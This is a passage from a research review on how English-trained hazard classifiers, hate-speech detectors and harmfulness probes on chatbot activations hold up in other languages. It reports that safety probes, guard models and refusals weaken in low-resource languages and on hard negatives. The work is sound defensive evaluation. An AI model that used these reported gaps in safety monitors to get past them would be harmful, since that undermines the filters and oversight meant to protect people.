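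These XLM-R and GPT-4 results date from 2023. mmBERT, which was pretrained on 1,833 languages, is the obvious candidate to improve on them, but a search found no SIB-200 score for it. On XTREME, an older collection of multilingual tasks, *MrBERT* (2026) reports average scores of 77.8 for mmBERT and 75.4 for the smaller XLM-R. mmBERT's lead is about as small as it is on XNLI, and most XTREME tasks also concentrate on languages that XLM-R already covers.

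More recent work on SIB-200 compared freezing an encoder with fine-tuning all of it. In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) trained the smaller XLM-R on the English sentences and tested it on German, Spanish, Persian, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kazakh, Korean and Russian. Accuracy was 88% with full fine-tuning and 72% when they trained only the final linear layer.

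A developer who froze XLM-R to save compute would lose 16 points in nine languages that the encoder covers well. This counts against the idea that a frozen encoder transfers better because English training cannot disturb it. The loss may not be specific to transfer, though, since a linear layer on frozen vectors may also be weaker in English.

Veitsman and colleagues recovered most of that loss without any topic labels. They first trained the encoder on pairs of translated sentences, so that translations got similar vectors and unrelated sentences got dissimilar ones. The frozen encoder then reached 82% to 87%, depending on the language pair and the training objective. Even training on Japanese and Kazakh pairs, with no English, added 11 points. Training on sentence pairs did not improve the fully fine-tuned encoder, and an objective that matched words instead of sentences made the frozen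 one worse.

A similar measure of alignment can help predict where a language model will do badly. Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment*, prompted three open models of 12 to 14 billion parameters on SIB-200 in 44 languages. They also measured how closely each model's internal vectors for a language matched those for English. For one measure, they found the English sentence with the closest vector to each sentence in another language and counted how often it was the correct translation.

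The correlation between alignment and F1 score across languages ranged from 0.68 to 0.97, depending on the model. These figures are somewhat inflated because the team tried 27 ways of measuring alignment and picked the best for each model. But the method needs only translated sentences, not labels, so a developer could use it to rank languages by how much to distrust a hazard classifier before collecting any hazardous documents. The results of Veitsman and colleagues suggest that a higher alignment score does not prove that the classifier has improved.

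The same experiment shows that a newer and larger model can cover fewer languages. Ministral 3, a 14-billion-parameter model, had an F1 score of only about 20 in Amharic. XLM-R, a much smaller encoder from 2019, had reached 84% accuracy in Amharic after training on 701 English sentences. F1 and accuracy are different measures, but that difference is not enough to explain such a large gap. Al Ali and colleagues conclude that Ministral supports fewer languages than the other models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

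*AfriqueLLM* (2026) gives SIB-200 scores for open language models with five worked examples in the prompt. Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) scored 80.8 in English, 66.5 in Swahili, 47.4 in Yoruba and 42.0 in Oromo. Lugha-Llama, a version of the model with further pretraining on African-language text, scored about the same in English but 73.1 in Yoruba and 67.4 in Oromo. Over 26 languages, most of them African, it averaged 72.4, compared with 59.6 for Llama 3.1. More text in the language helped here much as it had with encoders, but it did not guarantee a large gain. AfriqueLlama, another version with extra African text, averaged only 64.7, and its English score dropped to 66.3.

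A later revision of *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo et al., 2023) tested commercial models on 15 tasks, including SIB-200, and still found a gap between English and African languages. GPT-4o scored more than 25 points higher in English than in 14 African languages on average. Where the team could fine-tune models, these often beat prompted language models too. GPT-4o is now old, and the best current models would probably do better. But hazard filters have to process whole corpora, so developers tend to use small models, and the open-model results are a better guide to those.

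### Disease reports

Text used for disease monitoring is closer in subject to what a biothreat filter screens than text about sports or travel is. In *SPEED++*, Parekh, Kwan and colleagues (2024) built a system that searches social media posts for signs of an epidemic. They write that earlier multilingual systems of this kind, including one by Mutuvi and colleagues (2020), relied on keywords or simple classification methods.

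SPEED++ consists of about 5,100 tweets in English, Spanish, Hindi and Japanese about COVID-19, monkeypox, Zika and dengue. A model has to find the words that signal an event and assign each to one of seven types, such as infection, symptom, prevention or death. The team trained models only on 1,601 English tweets about COVID-19, then tested them on a new language, a new disease, or both. The Zika and dengue tweets are the most useful part of the test because they include English, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the new disease from that of the new language. The scores are F1, from 0 to 100.

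| Zika and dengue tweets | English | Hindi | Spanish | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list for each event type | 39.3 | 18.6 | 20.6 | 39.7 |
| GPT-3.5, with seven examples | 56.6 | 45.5 | 39.6 | 29.0 |
| Best basic model, trained on English COVID-19 tweets | 66.7 | 65.0 | 49.9 | 27.2 |
| Same model, plus machine-generated training data in other languages | 66.7 | 65.2 | 49.7 | 39.2 |

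On SPEED++, Hindi lost almost nothing, while Japanese lost 40 points. This gap doesn't appear on SIB-200, where English-trained XLM-R scored 90.1% in Hindi and 89.3% in Japanese. It probably arises partly because SPEED++ requires the model to mark individual words. Japanese has no spaces between words, so word boundaries learned from English don't carry over. If so, the problem would be much greater for filters that remove individual tokens, like the one Rathi and Radford tested in English, than for filters that score whole documents.

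The comparison is less controlled than in SIB-200 because the tweets differ between languages. Spanish may have scored below Hindi on dengue because the Spanish tweets were harder. On COVID-19 tweets, the same model scored 62.0 in Spanish and 60.1 in Hindi. The per-language results are also given only as F1 scores, without separate precision and recall, so a fall from 66.7 to 49.9 could mean many more misses, many more false alarms, or some of each, which are very different outcomes for a hazard filter.

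Parekh and colleagues note that keywords work worse in languages with richer morphology, where a word takes many forms and an exact search finds only some of them. Keywords scored about half as high in Hindi and Spanish as in English, even though the scoring was more lenient for keywords than for the trained models. Technical terms may vary less than everyday words such as "infected", but if the biothreat filter's gate were repaired by translating its terms, the translated list would still need entries for the different forms of each term.

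The team also trained a model on all four languages, none of them Chinese, and ran it on Chinese posts from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. It detected a sharp rise in epidemic-related posts by 30 December 2019, about three weeks before global tracking of infections began. In a separate test on one day of tweets in 65 languages, the number of events it found per country correlated at 0.73 with reported cases.

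These results are impressive for an early-warning system but weak evidence that a classifier would work as a filter. A monitor that misses half of the relevant posts every day can still detect a rise, because its count doubles when the true number doubles, whereas a filter with the same miss rate leaves half of the hazardous documents in the training data.

### Rare, long and closely similar documents

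Hazardous documents are rare, and neither test reproduces that rarity. In SIB-200, 22 of the 204 test sentences (11%) are about health, and Parekh and colleagues selected tweets for their similarity to known examples, partly to reduce annotation. If one document in a thousand is hazardous, a classifier that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate. Accuracy on balanced topics therefore does not measure recall on rare ones, and Adelani and colleagues report no per-topic recall from which to estimate it.

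SIB-200 uses single sentences and SPEED++ uses tweets, while a filter has to handle whole papers. A paper contains far more clues to its topic than a sentence does, so scores in weak languages might be higher on papers than on these datasets. But the encoder's token limit may cut off the hazardous passage, especially in languages that need more tokens than English for the same text.

The most serious omission is probably hard negatives, which are harmless texts that closely resemble hazardous ones. SIB-200 removed some of the difficult boundaries by dropping a "nature" topic that overlapped with science and geography and made the classifier noticeably worse. When XLM-R was trained and tested in English on a 14-topic version, its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 82.3%. Separating a dangerous virology protocol from an ordinary one requires a finer distinction than any of these 14 topics does, and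 the published transfer results across 205 languages cover only the seven broad topics.

Accuracy on SIB-200 also doesn't show whether scores shift between languages. The classifier gives each of the seven topics a score and picks the highest. Suppose a health sentence scores 3 for health and 0 for the next-best topic in English, and its translation scores 1 and −2. The classifier still picks health, so the accuracy is unchanged, but a hazard filter with a threshold of 2 would flag the English sentence and miss the translation. The accuracies of 89.1% for Georgian and 87.5% for Khmer are therefore good evidence that the encoder separates topics in those languages, but a threshold set on English documents could still be wrong for both.

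## Hate-speech detectors moved from English to other languages

Hate-speech detection resembles hazard filtering more closely than topic classification does, because the classifier makes a single yes-or-no decision about harm. Researchers have also studied transfer from English for longer with hate speech than with any other harm. Most of the studies report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless text. This score mixes missed hate with false alarms, and a classifier that never flags anything still scores between 0.2 and 0.5, depending on how common hate is in the test set. The three early studies below do not report recall on hateful text, although their other figures sometimes allow an estimate.

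### Early transfer from English

Pelicon, Shekhar and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-shot Cross-lingual Content Filtering*, trained two classifiers on English tweets about immigrants and women. One was a fully fine-tuned multilingual BERT, and the other was a small network trained on frozen vectors from LASER, an encoder built for cross-lingual transfer. They tested both on Spanish, German, Indonesian and Arabic posts.

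The better of the two models reached a macro F1 of 0.65 in Spanish, where the best published model trained on Spanish had 0.73. In Arabic it reached 0.55 against a published 0.89, though on a different test split. In Indonesian both models were right about 58% of the time, the same as always guessing the larger class. They did better at detecting offensive language, a broader category. There, multilingual BERT scored 0.83 in English and 0.71 in German, where a model trained on German scored 0.77.

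The hate-speech classifiers also scored poorly in English, at 0.50 or below, so the change of language can't explain all of the low scores elsewhere. Nozza (2021), in *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, found a likely reason in the same English data. The researchers who collected it had searched for particular words and hashtags, such as #SendThemBack, and the classifier learned to rely on them. Trained and tested on English tweets about immigrants, it scored 0.368. Removing the hashtags from the training data raised the score to 0.438, and training on Spanish tweets instead raised it to 0.596.

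Nozza separated hate against immigrants from hate against women and used English, Italian and Spanish data with consistent definitions. The table shows macro F1.

| | Multilingual BERT, trained in the test language | Multilingual BERT, trained in English | XLM-R, trained in the test language | XLM-R, trained in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants, Italian | 0.777 | 0.590 | – | – |
| Immigrants, Spanish | 0.630 | 0.633 | – | – |
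| Women, Italian | 0.808 | 0.449 | 0.806 | 0.604 |
| Women, Spanish | 0.839 | 0.546 | 0.859 | 0.658 |

Classifiers trained on English labels detected hate against immigrants as well as those trained on Spanish labels, but they failed badly at detecting hate against women, mostly because of swearing. The Italian phrase *porca puttana* is literally an insult to women, but Italians use it much as English speakers use "damn it". English has no equivalent usage, so a classifier trained without Italian examples treated the phrase as a literal insult.

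The classifier flagged all 276 Italian test tweets containing that phrase, though every one was harmless. The test set had 1,000 tweets, so those errors alone put the false-positive rate above 27%. Removing such expressions from the data raised the English-to-Italian score from 0.449 to 0.662, which closed more than half of the gap to the Italian-trained model. The effect is probably smaller on ordinary text, because the tweets were collected by keyword, which put these expressions in 29% of the Italian test tweets and 78% of the Spanish ones.

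These errors are false alarms, so the steep fall in F1 is compatible with fairly high recall.

### What a few hundred local labels added

Nozza also found that adding 25 Italian tweets, 1% of the Italian training set, to the English and Spanish data raised the Italian score from 0.440 to 0.660.

Röttger, Nozza and colleagues measured this more systematically in *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages* (2022). They used XLM-T, a version of XLM-R with further pretraining on 198 million Twitter posts, because it strongly outperformed XLM-R in initial experiments. They first trained some copies on 20,000 English examples. They then trained these copies, and others with no English training, on between 10 and 2,000 examples in the target language, with ten random samples of each size. The table shows macro F1 on test posts from the same source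 as the target-language examples. The English examples for these results came from a set that people had written to fool classifiers.

| | 20 local examples | 20, after English | 200 local examples | 200, after English | 2,000 local examples | 2,000, after English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Portuguese | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
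| Italian | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Arabic | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Hindi | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

English training was worth 15 points on average with 20 local examples and almost nothing with 2,000. Scores rose quickly up to about 200 local examples and slowly after that. Röttger and colleagues fitted the curve

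F = β₀ + β₁ ln(N)

where N is the number of local examples. Under this formula every doubling of N adds the same amount, between 1.1 and 2.7 points for the models in the table that started with English. Going from 1,000 labels to 2,000 therefore gains no more than going from 100 to 200, at ten times the cost.

The Hindi row shows that macro F1 can hide a complete failure. Only 12.3% of the Hindi tweets were hateful, so a classifier that flags nothing would score about 0.47. XLM-T got that score after training on 200 Hindi examples and no English, so it probably caught almost none of the hateful tweets. A random sample of 200 contained only about 25 hateful tweets, too few to learn from without training on English first.

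Röttger and colleagues then tested the same models on Multilingual HateCheck, which has about 3,000 short statements per language, covering several kinds of hate and harmless statements that resemble it. On this test, more training data in the target language could make the classifier worse. The Arabic model first trained on the adversarial English set scored 0.60 with 20 Arabic examples but 0.31 with 2,000, while its score on ordinary Arabic test tweets rose from 0.52 to 0.70. Another Arabic model, first trained on a different English set, fell to 0.26. A model that flagged nothing would score 0.23, so this one must have caught only a few percent of the hateful statements.

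The Arabic tweets came from a search for keywords about religious sects, and the Hindi ones from trending hashtags about Covid and politics. The models apparently learned to recognise hate on those topics and stopped recognising it elsewhere. The choice of English data mattered too. With 20 Italian examples, the model first trained on the adversarial English set scored 0.79 on the Italian HateCheck statements, against 0.55 for one first trained on ordinary English tweets.

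### Newer models

Larger models have not removed the loss. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, fine-tuned Llama 3, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on each of 14 languages and tested every version on all 14. The version trained on about 9,000 English labels scored 78 in French, 74 in Spanish and 69 in German, while versions trained in those languages scored 94, 90 and 90. A version of Llama 3 tuned to follow instructions, given a prompt but no hate-speech training, scored 76, 79 and 74, higher than the English-trained version in Spanish and German.

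English is not always the best training language, either. Training on Urdu gave the same scores in Hindi (85) and Bengali (79) as training on those languages themselves. Transfer was somewhat better between similar languages, with a correlation of 0.46 between similarity and F1. Pooling the training data from all 14 languages raised the English, French and Spanish scores but lowered the Persian and Malay scores by 16 points each, so a single classifier trained on all the labels could perform worse in the languages that most need help. Pooling only languages that had transferred well to one another worked better, though the team chose those groups using the same test results.

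Bokaei and colleagues read individual errors and found that detection of explicit hate transferred even between unrelated languages. A model trained on Persian recognised a French death threat that included a racial insult. A model trained on Spanish caught open insults in Chinese but missed hate that relied on a historical allusion. The survey *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) likewise describes transfer as uneven and poor at preserving subtle social meaning.

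Each of those 14 datasets has its own sources and annotators, so some of the apparent gap between languages comes from differences between the datasets. XHate-999 avoids this problem by using the same 999 texts in each language, translated from English. In *Vicinal Risk Minimization for Few-Shot Cross-lingual Transfer in Abusive Language Detection*, De la Peña Sarracén, Litschko and colleagues (2023) trained multilingual BERT on English. Its F1 on XHate-999 was 0.81 in English, 0.72 in German, 0.63 in Russian and 0.36 in Turkish. The translated texts contain little local slang, so the encoder itself probably accounts for much of the drop.

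Adding 100 labelled examples alone helped much less in this study than in the earlier ones. The Turkish score rose to 0.41 and the Russian score hardly changed. Blending those examples with labelled texts in the other languages to create synthetic training data raised the Turkish score to 0.72, so ordinary fine-tuning had not used all the information in the labels. Further pretraining on unlabelled abusive text reduced misses but also lowered precision, a trade-off that would suit a hazard filter.

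### Recall on hate without slurs

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) gives the clearest recent figures for recall. It reviews the field and tests five open systems on HateCheck in 11 languages. The tests measured how often each system caught implicit hate, meaning hateful statements with no slurs or profanity, and how often it flagged harmless look-alikes, such as a post that quotes hate to condemn it.

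The table covers two of the systems. One is a toxicity classifier built on the larger XLM-R and trained on all the languages shown except Portuguese. The other is the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, a guard model, meaning a classifier that labels a chatbot's prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. AUROC here measures how well each system separates implicit hate from the harmless look-alikes.

| | XLM-R classifier: recall | Harmless flagged | AUROC | Qwen3Guard: recall | Harmless flagged | AUROC |
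|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57.9% | 51.8% | 0.52 | 91.4% | 26.2% | 0.84 |
| French | 45.7% | 41.9% | 0.53 | 87.9% | 30.3% | 0.80 |
| Portuguese | 75.4% | 57.8% | 0.62 | 87.7% | 25.6% | 0.82 |
| Mandarin | 81.4% | 61.8% | 0.62 | 75.7% | 23.0% | 0.80 |
| Arabic | 48.3% | 43.9% | 0.56 | 36.6% | 28.7% | 0.59 |
| Hindi, in Latin letters | 81.4% | 57.7% | 0.64 | 22.9% | 19.9% | 0.54 |

The XLM-R classifier performs close to chance in every language, including English. Its typical score for a harmless look-alike ranges from 0.03 in French to 0.83 in Portuguese, so its recall depends mostly on where each language's scores fall relative to the threshold. A few labeled examples in each language could be used to adjust the threshold, but with an AUROC of 0.62, no threshold would make the classifier a good filter.

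Qwen3Guard separates implicit hate from harmless look-alikes much better in most languages, but not in Arabic or romanised Hindi. Native speakers who labelled the same Arabic cases reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless cases) of 0.86, so the statements were not too ambiguous to classify. PolyGuard, another guard model, caught 84% of the Arabic implicit hate but also flagged 69% of the harmless look-alikes.

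A word list was the worst of the five. It was written in Devanagari, the usual Hindi script, so it matched nothing in romanised Hindi. It raised no false alarms there, but it also missed all of the implicit hate. A test that counted only false alarms would have ranked Hindi as the best-served language. An English keyword filter would fail the same way in most languages.

All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that sells detection based on behaviour instead of words, so they have an interest in showing that existing systems fail. However, they used public data and open models, and did not test any Tuteliq product. They also used the guard models outside their intended task, which is to judge requests to a chatbot.

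### Which errors would carry over to hazard filters

None of these experiments included technical documents, so what they imply for hazard filters is inference.

Hate-speech detectors' trouble with local terms should carry over in part to hazard classifiers. In *SEAHateCheck*, a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) found that slang was the hardest category for the models they tested. Technical writing has less slang, and species names are usually the same Latin words everywhere, but other terms differ between languages. German speakers call anthrax *Milzbrand*, and Chinese speakers write most chemical names in Chinese characters. Forum posts and informal guides probably use local trade names and code words, so recall would probably fall further on them than on journal articles.

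Hazard classifiers are also likely to raise false alarms on words that have another local meaning, especially if they use translated keyword lists. The French word *charbon* means both anthrax and coal, and *rage* means both rabies and fury. A list that contained either would match many harmless pages. An encoder that handles French well can usually use context to distinguish the meanings, but one that handles a language poorly may default to the literal or most familiar meaning, as Nozza's classifiers did.

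Single-word errors should matter less in longer texts. The statements in SEAHateCheck average about ten words, so one misread insult can decide the result, which is much less likely in a full paper. But the biothreat filter removes a document if it flags even one chunk, which would weaken this advantage of length.

Cultural disagreement about what counts as harmful should be a smaller problem for hazard classifiers than for hate-speech detectors. French annotators labelled as hateful 55% of the harmless examples in HateCheck that resemble hate speech, so even a classifier that matched HateCheck's labels perfectly would have disagreed with them. A laboratory procedure that works in one country works in another, and experts anywhere could in principle apply the same definition of hazardous, though they may still disagree about borderline papers.

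Detection of explicit hate transfers well because its strong words have close equivalents in other languages, and recognition of a technical paper's subject should transfer for the same reason. Harmless papers on the same subjects as hazardous ones, such as ordinary virology papers, are a greater worry. The XLM-R classifier's AUROC of 0.52 to 0.64 on hateful and harmless statements with similar wording suggests that a filter could confuse these papers with hazardous ones even where its topic accuracy is high. Hazard documents may contain clearer evidence than a ten-word statement, so the AUROC range itself should not carry over.

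The advice to collect a few hundred local labels also needs adjusting, because hazardous documents may be much rarer than hate was in the local datasets that Röttger and colleagues sampled from, where it made up 12% to 42%. If one document in a thousand is hazardous, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none, and finding 25 would mean reading about 25,000. Searching by keyword would shorten the work, but researchers collected the tweets in the Arabic and Hindi hate datasets that way, and models trained on them missed almost all other kinds of hate. Machine-translating known hazardous documents would avoid the search, but the classifier might learn to recognise translations. A safer training set would probably combine keyword-matched and translated documents with ones that local experts pick from several sources. Developers would need to keep some of the expert-picked documents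 out of training to test recall.

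## Harmfulness probes: lost separation or a misplaced threshold

Most of the hate-speech studies scored their classifiers at a single threshold, so their results cannot show whether a classifier could no longer distinguish hateful from harmless text in a new language or only gave all text lower scores. In 2026, several teams tested this more directly on the internal activations of chatbots and reached conflicting conclusions.

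### What a probe measures

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector of activations for every token. Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on the activations at one layer without changing the model.

To build a harmfulness probe, researchers run harmful and harmless requests through the model and store the vector of the last token. The model reads from left to right, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole request. The simplest probe needs just two averages. If μ_H is the average vector of the harmful requests and μ_N that of the harmless ones, the harmfulness direction is

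v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

where the double bars give the length of a vector, so v has length 1. A new request with vector h gets the score s = h · v, and a higher score means a more harmful request.

A probe trained on English requests and applied to Swahili ones works much like a hazard classifier with a frozen encoder, although requests are much shorter than documents. Developers also train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, which probably makes harmfulness stand out more in the chatbots' activations than in the vectors of a general encoder such as XLM-R.

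### Lower scores, but still separated

Chatbots refuse fewer harmful requests in languages with little training text. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl. The ten high-resource languages each make up more than 1% of it, and the six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) each make up less than 0.1%. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the high-resource languages and 43.9% in the low-resource ones.

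A model might answer a harmful request because its activations don't distinguish that request from a harmless one, or because they do but this doesn't lead to a refusal. Only the first would be a problem for a filter, because a filter needs only a score and doesn't depend on the model refusing.

To find out which it was, Aziz and colleagues computed one harmfulness direction from all ten high-resource languages and applied it to the others. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a public list of harmful instructions, and two similar collections, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The PolyRefuse dataset already included translations of many of these requests, and the team used Google Translate to add nine more languages. Each language had 572 harmful and 500 harmless test requests.

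The direction still separated the two groups, with AUROC far above chance for every model and language and above 0.85 for most. However, harmful requests in the low-resource languages scored lower on average in all three models. A threshold set on high-resource languages often fit them poorly, especially with Qwen and Llama.

The team then kept the direction fixed and moved only the threshold, choosing the value that gave the best F1 on a few labelled requests in the target language. One or two harmful requests and as many harmless ones were often enough to improve F1 on the test set. Computing a new direction from the same requests usually worked less well, so a developer with very few local labels gets more from adjusting the threshold than from training a new classifier.

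A simple calculation shows why so few labels can help. Suppose the harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves whose means are four standard deviations apart, and the developer sets the threshold halfway between the scores of one harmful and one harmless example. The threshold then varies around its ideal position with a standard deviation about 0.7 times that of the scores. About two thirds of the time, recall is between 90% and 99.7%, compared with 97.7% at the ideal threshold. The developer would still need a larger labelled sample to measure the filter's actual recall.

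Local labels from one low-resource language sometimes helped in another. With Gemma, F1 averaged 0.912 when the local examples came from the test language and 0.908 when they came from a different low-resource language. With Llama, the average fell from 0.804 to 0.628, which is lower than the F1 of about 0.70 that flagging every request would score on this test set. Aziz and colleagues found no pattern by language family or script that would predict which languages can share labels.

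The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. The paper concludes only that a "complete absence" of harmfulness information cannot explain many of the failures, and an AUROC of 0.85 is far from intact separation. If the scores for harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves with the same spread, a filter with that AUROC that catches 90% of harmful requests also flags 43% of harmless ones, even after its threshold is adjusted for any shift in the scores.

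A classifier can catch fewer harmful prompts at a low false-positive rate than its AUROC suggests. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested a guard model with an AUROC of 0.94 that caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%. It would have caught about 45% if its scores for harmful and harmless prompts had followed bell curves of equal width.

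### The same kind of probe with harder negatives

The Alpaca instructions have little in common with the harmful requests, so a probe can tell them apart by vocabulary or phrasing without detecting harm. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, repeated the experiment with hard negatives, here harmless requests worded much like harmful ones.

They took these from *XSTest*, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote to catch chatbots that refuse too much. It has 250 safe questions in English and 200 unsafe ones, most of which differ from a safe question by only a few words. For example, a safe question about how to kill a Python process is paired with an unsafe one about how to kill a person. Other safe questions are about where to buy a can of coke or how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft.

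Balani and Panda translated 450 easy and 450 hard prompts into nine languages with Meta's open translation model NLLB, then ran the prompts through Qwen2.5-7B and Cohere's multilingual Aya Expanse 8B. For each set, they trained a logistic regression on the English activations only, picked the layer that worked best in English, and applied the probe to the other languages. The probe for the hard set had therefore been trained on English hard negatives.

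The table gives AUROC. The resource tiers follow the amount of data NLLB had for each language. The translation score, chrF, compares the characters of the English original with those of a translation back into English, and a perfect match scores 100. The last column is an estimate from the AUROC for Qwen with hard negatives, again assuming bell curves of equal spread.

| | Tier | Translation score | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard | Harmless flagged at 90% recall (estimate) |
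|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | source | 100.0 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.5% |
| French | high | 72.8 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 | 1% |
| Spanish | high | 76.6 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 2% |
| Mandarin | high | 62.4 | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 | 10% |
| Vietnamese | mid | 67.6 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 5% |
| Arabic | mid | 67.7 | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 | 11% |
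| Hindi | mid | 72.0 | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 | 21% |
| Swahili | low | 61.9 | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 | 56% |
| Telugu | low | 68.6 | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 | 55% |
| Amharic | low | 55.5 | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 | 86% |

With easy negatives, transfer looks nearly perfect in every language, much as Aziz and colleagues found. With hard negatives on Qwen, AUROC fell by an average of 0.017 in high-resource languages, 0.042 in mid-resource ones and 0.276 in low-resource ones. In Amharic, the probe was barely better than chance. Results on Aya were almost the same.

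The estimates in the last column also show that small drops in AUROC matter. Even at Hindi's AUROC of 0.931, a filter would flag about a fifth of the harmless look-alikes.

Probes also perform worse on hard negatives in English if they have not trained on any. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained probes on broad harmful and harmless data and then tested them on 450 pairs of harmful and harmless requests matched by topic. AUROC fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.701 and 0.860. At the original thresholds, the probes still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests, but they also flagged 69% to 99% of the matched harmless ones.

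Training on matched pairs restored the distinction in the three models Schwarz tried it on. Balani and Panda's probe was also trained on matched pairs in English but still failed in Amharic, so English hard negatives alone don't seem to be enough for a language the model covers poorly.

### How far the hard-negative result can be trusted

The experiment is small, with 450 prompts per condition and three low-resource languages, and the 95% confidence interval for Telugu on Qwen is wide, from 0.666 to 0.899. But the intervals for all three languages lie well below the high-resource scores, and the same three did worst on both models.

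Balani and Panda also misdescribe XSTest, calling its 200 unsafe prompts safe requests written to resemble unsafe ones. This is probably a writing error, since their group sizes match XSTest's own labels. It would not change the AUROC, because the probe would still be separating the same two groups of prompts.

Two design choices may exaggerate the differences between languages. First, the probe was tested on translations of the same English prompts it was trained on. With only 450 prompts and thousands of dimensions, it could partly memorise them, which would help most in languages whose vectors lie close to English. Second, on Qwen the easy-negative probe used layer 13 and the hard-negative probe used layer 23. Activations may depend more on the text's language in some layers than in others, so part of the drop could come from the change of layer.

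The translations are a more serious concern. Across the nine languages, translation score and AUROC drop on Qwen correlated at −0.75, but without Amharic the correlation shrank to −0.46 and was no longer significant. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had nearly the same translation score, yet Telugu's AUROC drop was five times that of Arabic and about eleven times that of Vietnamese. Balani and Panda conclude that translation quality cannot fully explain the drops.

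ChrF is a poor check on translations of XSTest because many of the test's safe questions rely on English idioms and double meanings, such as killing time or smashing an exam. If NLLB translates "kill time" word for word into a language without that idiom, the result may sound violent or make no sense, yet translating it back word for word returns "kill time" and a perfect score. Some of the "harmless" Telugu or Amharic prompts may therefore no longer be clearly harmless, and only native speakers could check this.

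Balani and Panda also report that resource tier still predicts the drop after controlling for translation score, with partial correlations of 0.695 on Qwen (p = 0.038) and 0.709 on Aya (p = 0.032). These p-values match the formula for an ordinary correlation across nine points, which doesn't account for the control variable. Accounting for it raises them to about 0.056 and 0.049, so the evidence is borderline.

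### Tokenizer fertility

Languages with little training text also tend to need more tokens for the same content. Tokenizer fertility is the number of tokens a text needs per word of its English equivalent. With Qwen's tokenizer, the fertility of Balani and Panda's prompts was 1.07 in Mandarin, 5.16 in Amharic, 5.34 in Hindi and 8.19 in Telugu.

At Telugu's rate of 8.19 tokens per English word, a 512-token window holds the equivalent of about 62 English words, a short paragraph. At Mandarin's rate of 1.07, it holds about 480. Even mmBERT's longer window holds only about 1,000 words' worth of Telugu. Each encoder has its own tokenizer, and XLM-R probably splits Telugu less finely than Qwen does, but a developer can measure an encoder's rate in minutes on any parallel text.

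The prompts were single sentences, so the limited window cannot explain the probe results. High fertility could still weaken a probe. When a tokenizer cuts a word into eight fragments, each fragment carries little meaning, and the model has to combine them before it can use the word. A probe that uses only the last token also depends on the model to carry information there from many more positions.

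Fertility correlated with the drop in AUROC, at 0.59 on Qwen (p = 0.093) and 0.72 on Aya (p = 0.029). Once Balani and Panda controlled for fertility as well as translation score, resource tier was no longer significant on either model, and its partial correlation fell to 0.28 on Qwen and 0.42 on Aya. Fertility was not significant after controlling for tier and translation score either. Nine languages are too few to separate the effects of fertility and resource tier, which usually vary together.

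Hindi is the best evidence that fertility is not the sole cause of the drop in AUROC. Its fertility on Qwen is slightly higher than Amharic's, but its AUROC fell by 0.069, compared with 0.416 for Amharic.

A larger sample gave a similar result. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) measured how closely a different direction, one linked to a chatbot's assistant persona, matches its English counterpart in other languages. The match was worse in languages whose speakers have higher fertility (rank correlation −0.875). But across about 30 languages, a language's share of Common Crawl still predicted the match after controlling for fertility. Fertility and scarce training text therefore both seem to matter, at least for that direction.

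Fertility, the number of tokens per word, depends on the tokenizer as well as the language, so it is one of the easier problems to fix in a new encoder. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) compares two tokenizers trained on the same text that differ only in which characters can form part of a word. Nepali went from 4.78 tokens per word to 1.58, while English barely changed. *Parallel Tokenizers* (2025) reports a smaller reduction, 0.32 tokens per word on average, from aligning the vocabulary across languages.

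No one has yet tested whether a better tokenizer restores separation on hard negatives. Balani and Panda suggest this experiment, which would help show how much of the loss comes from fertility.

### Two more tests of English-trained probes

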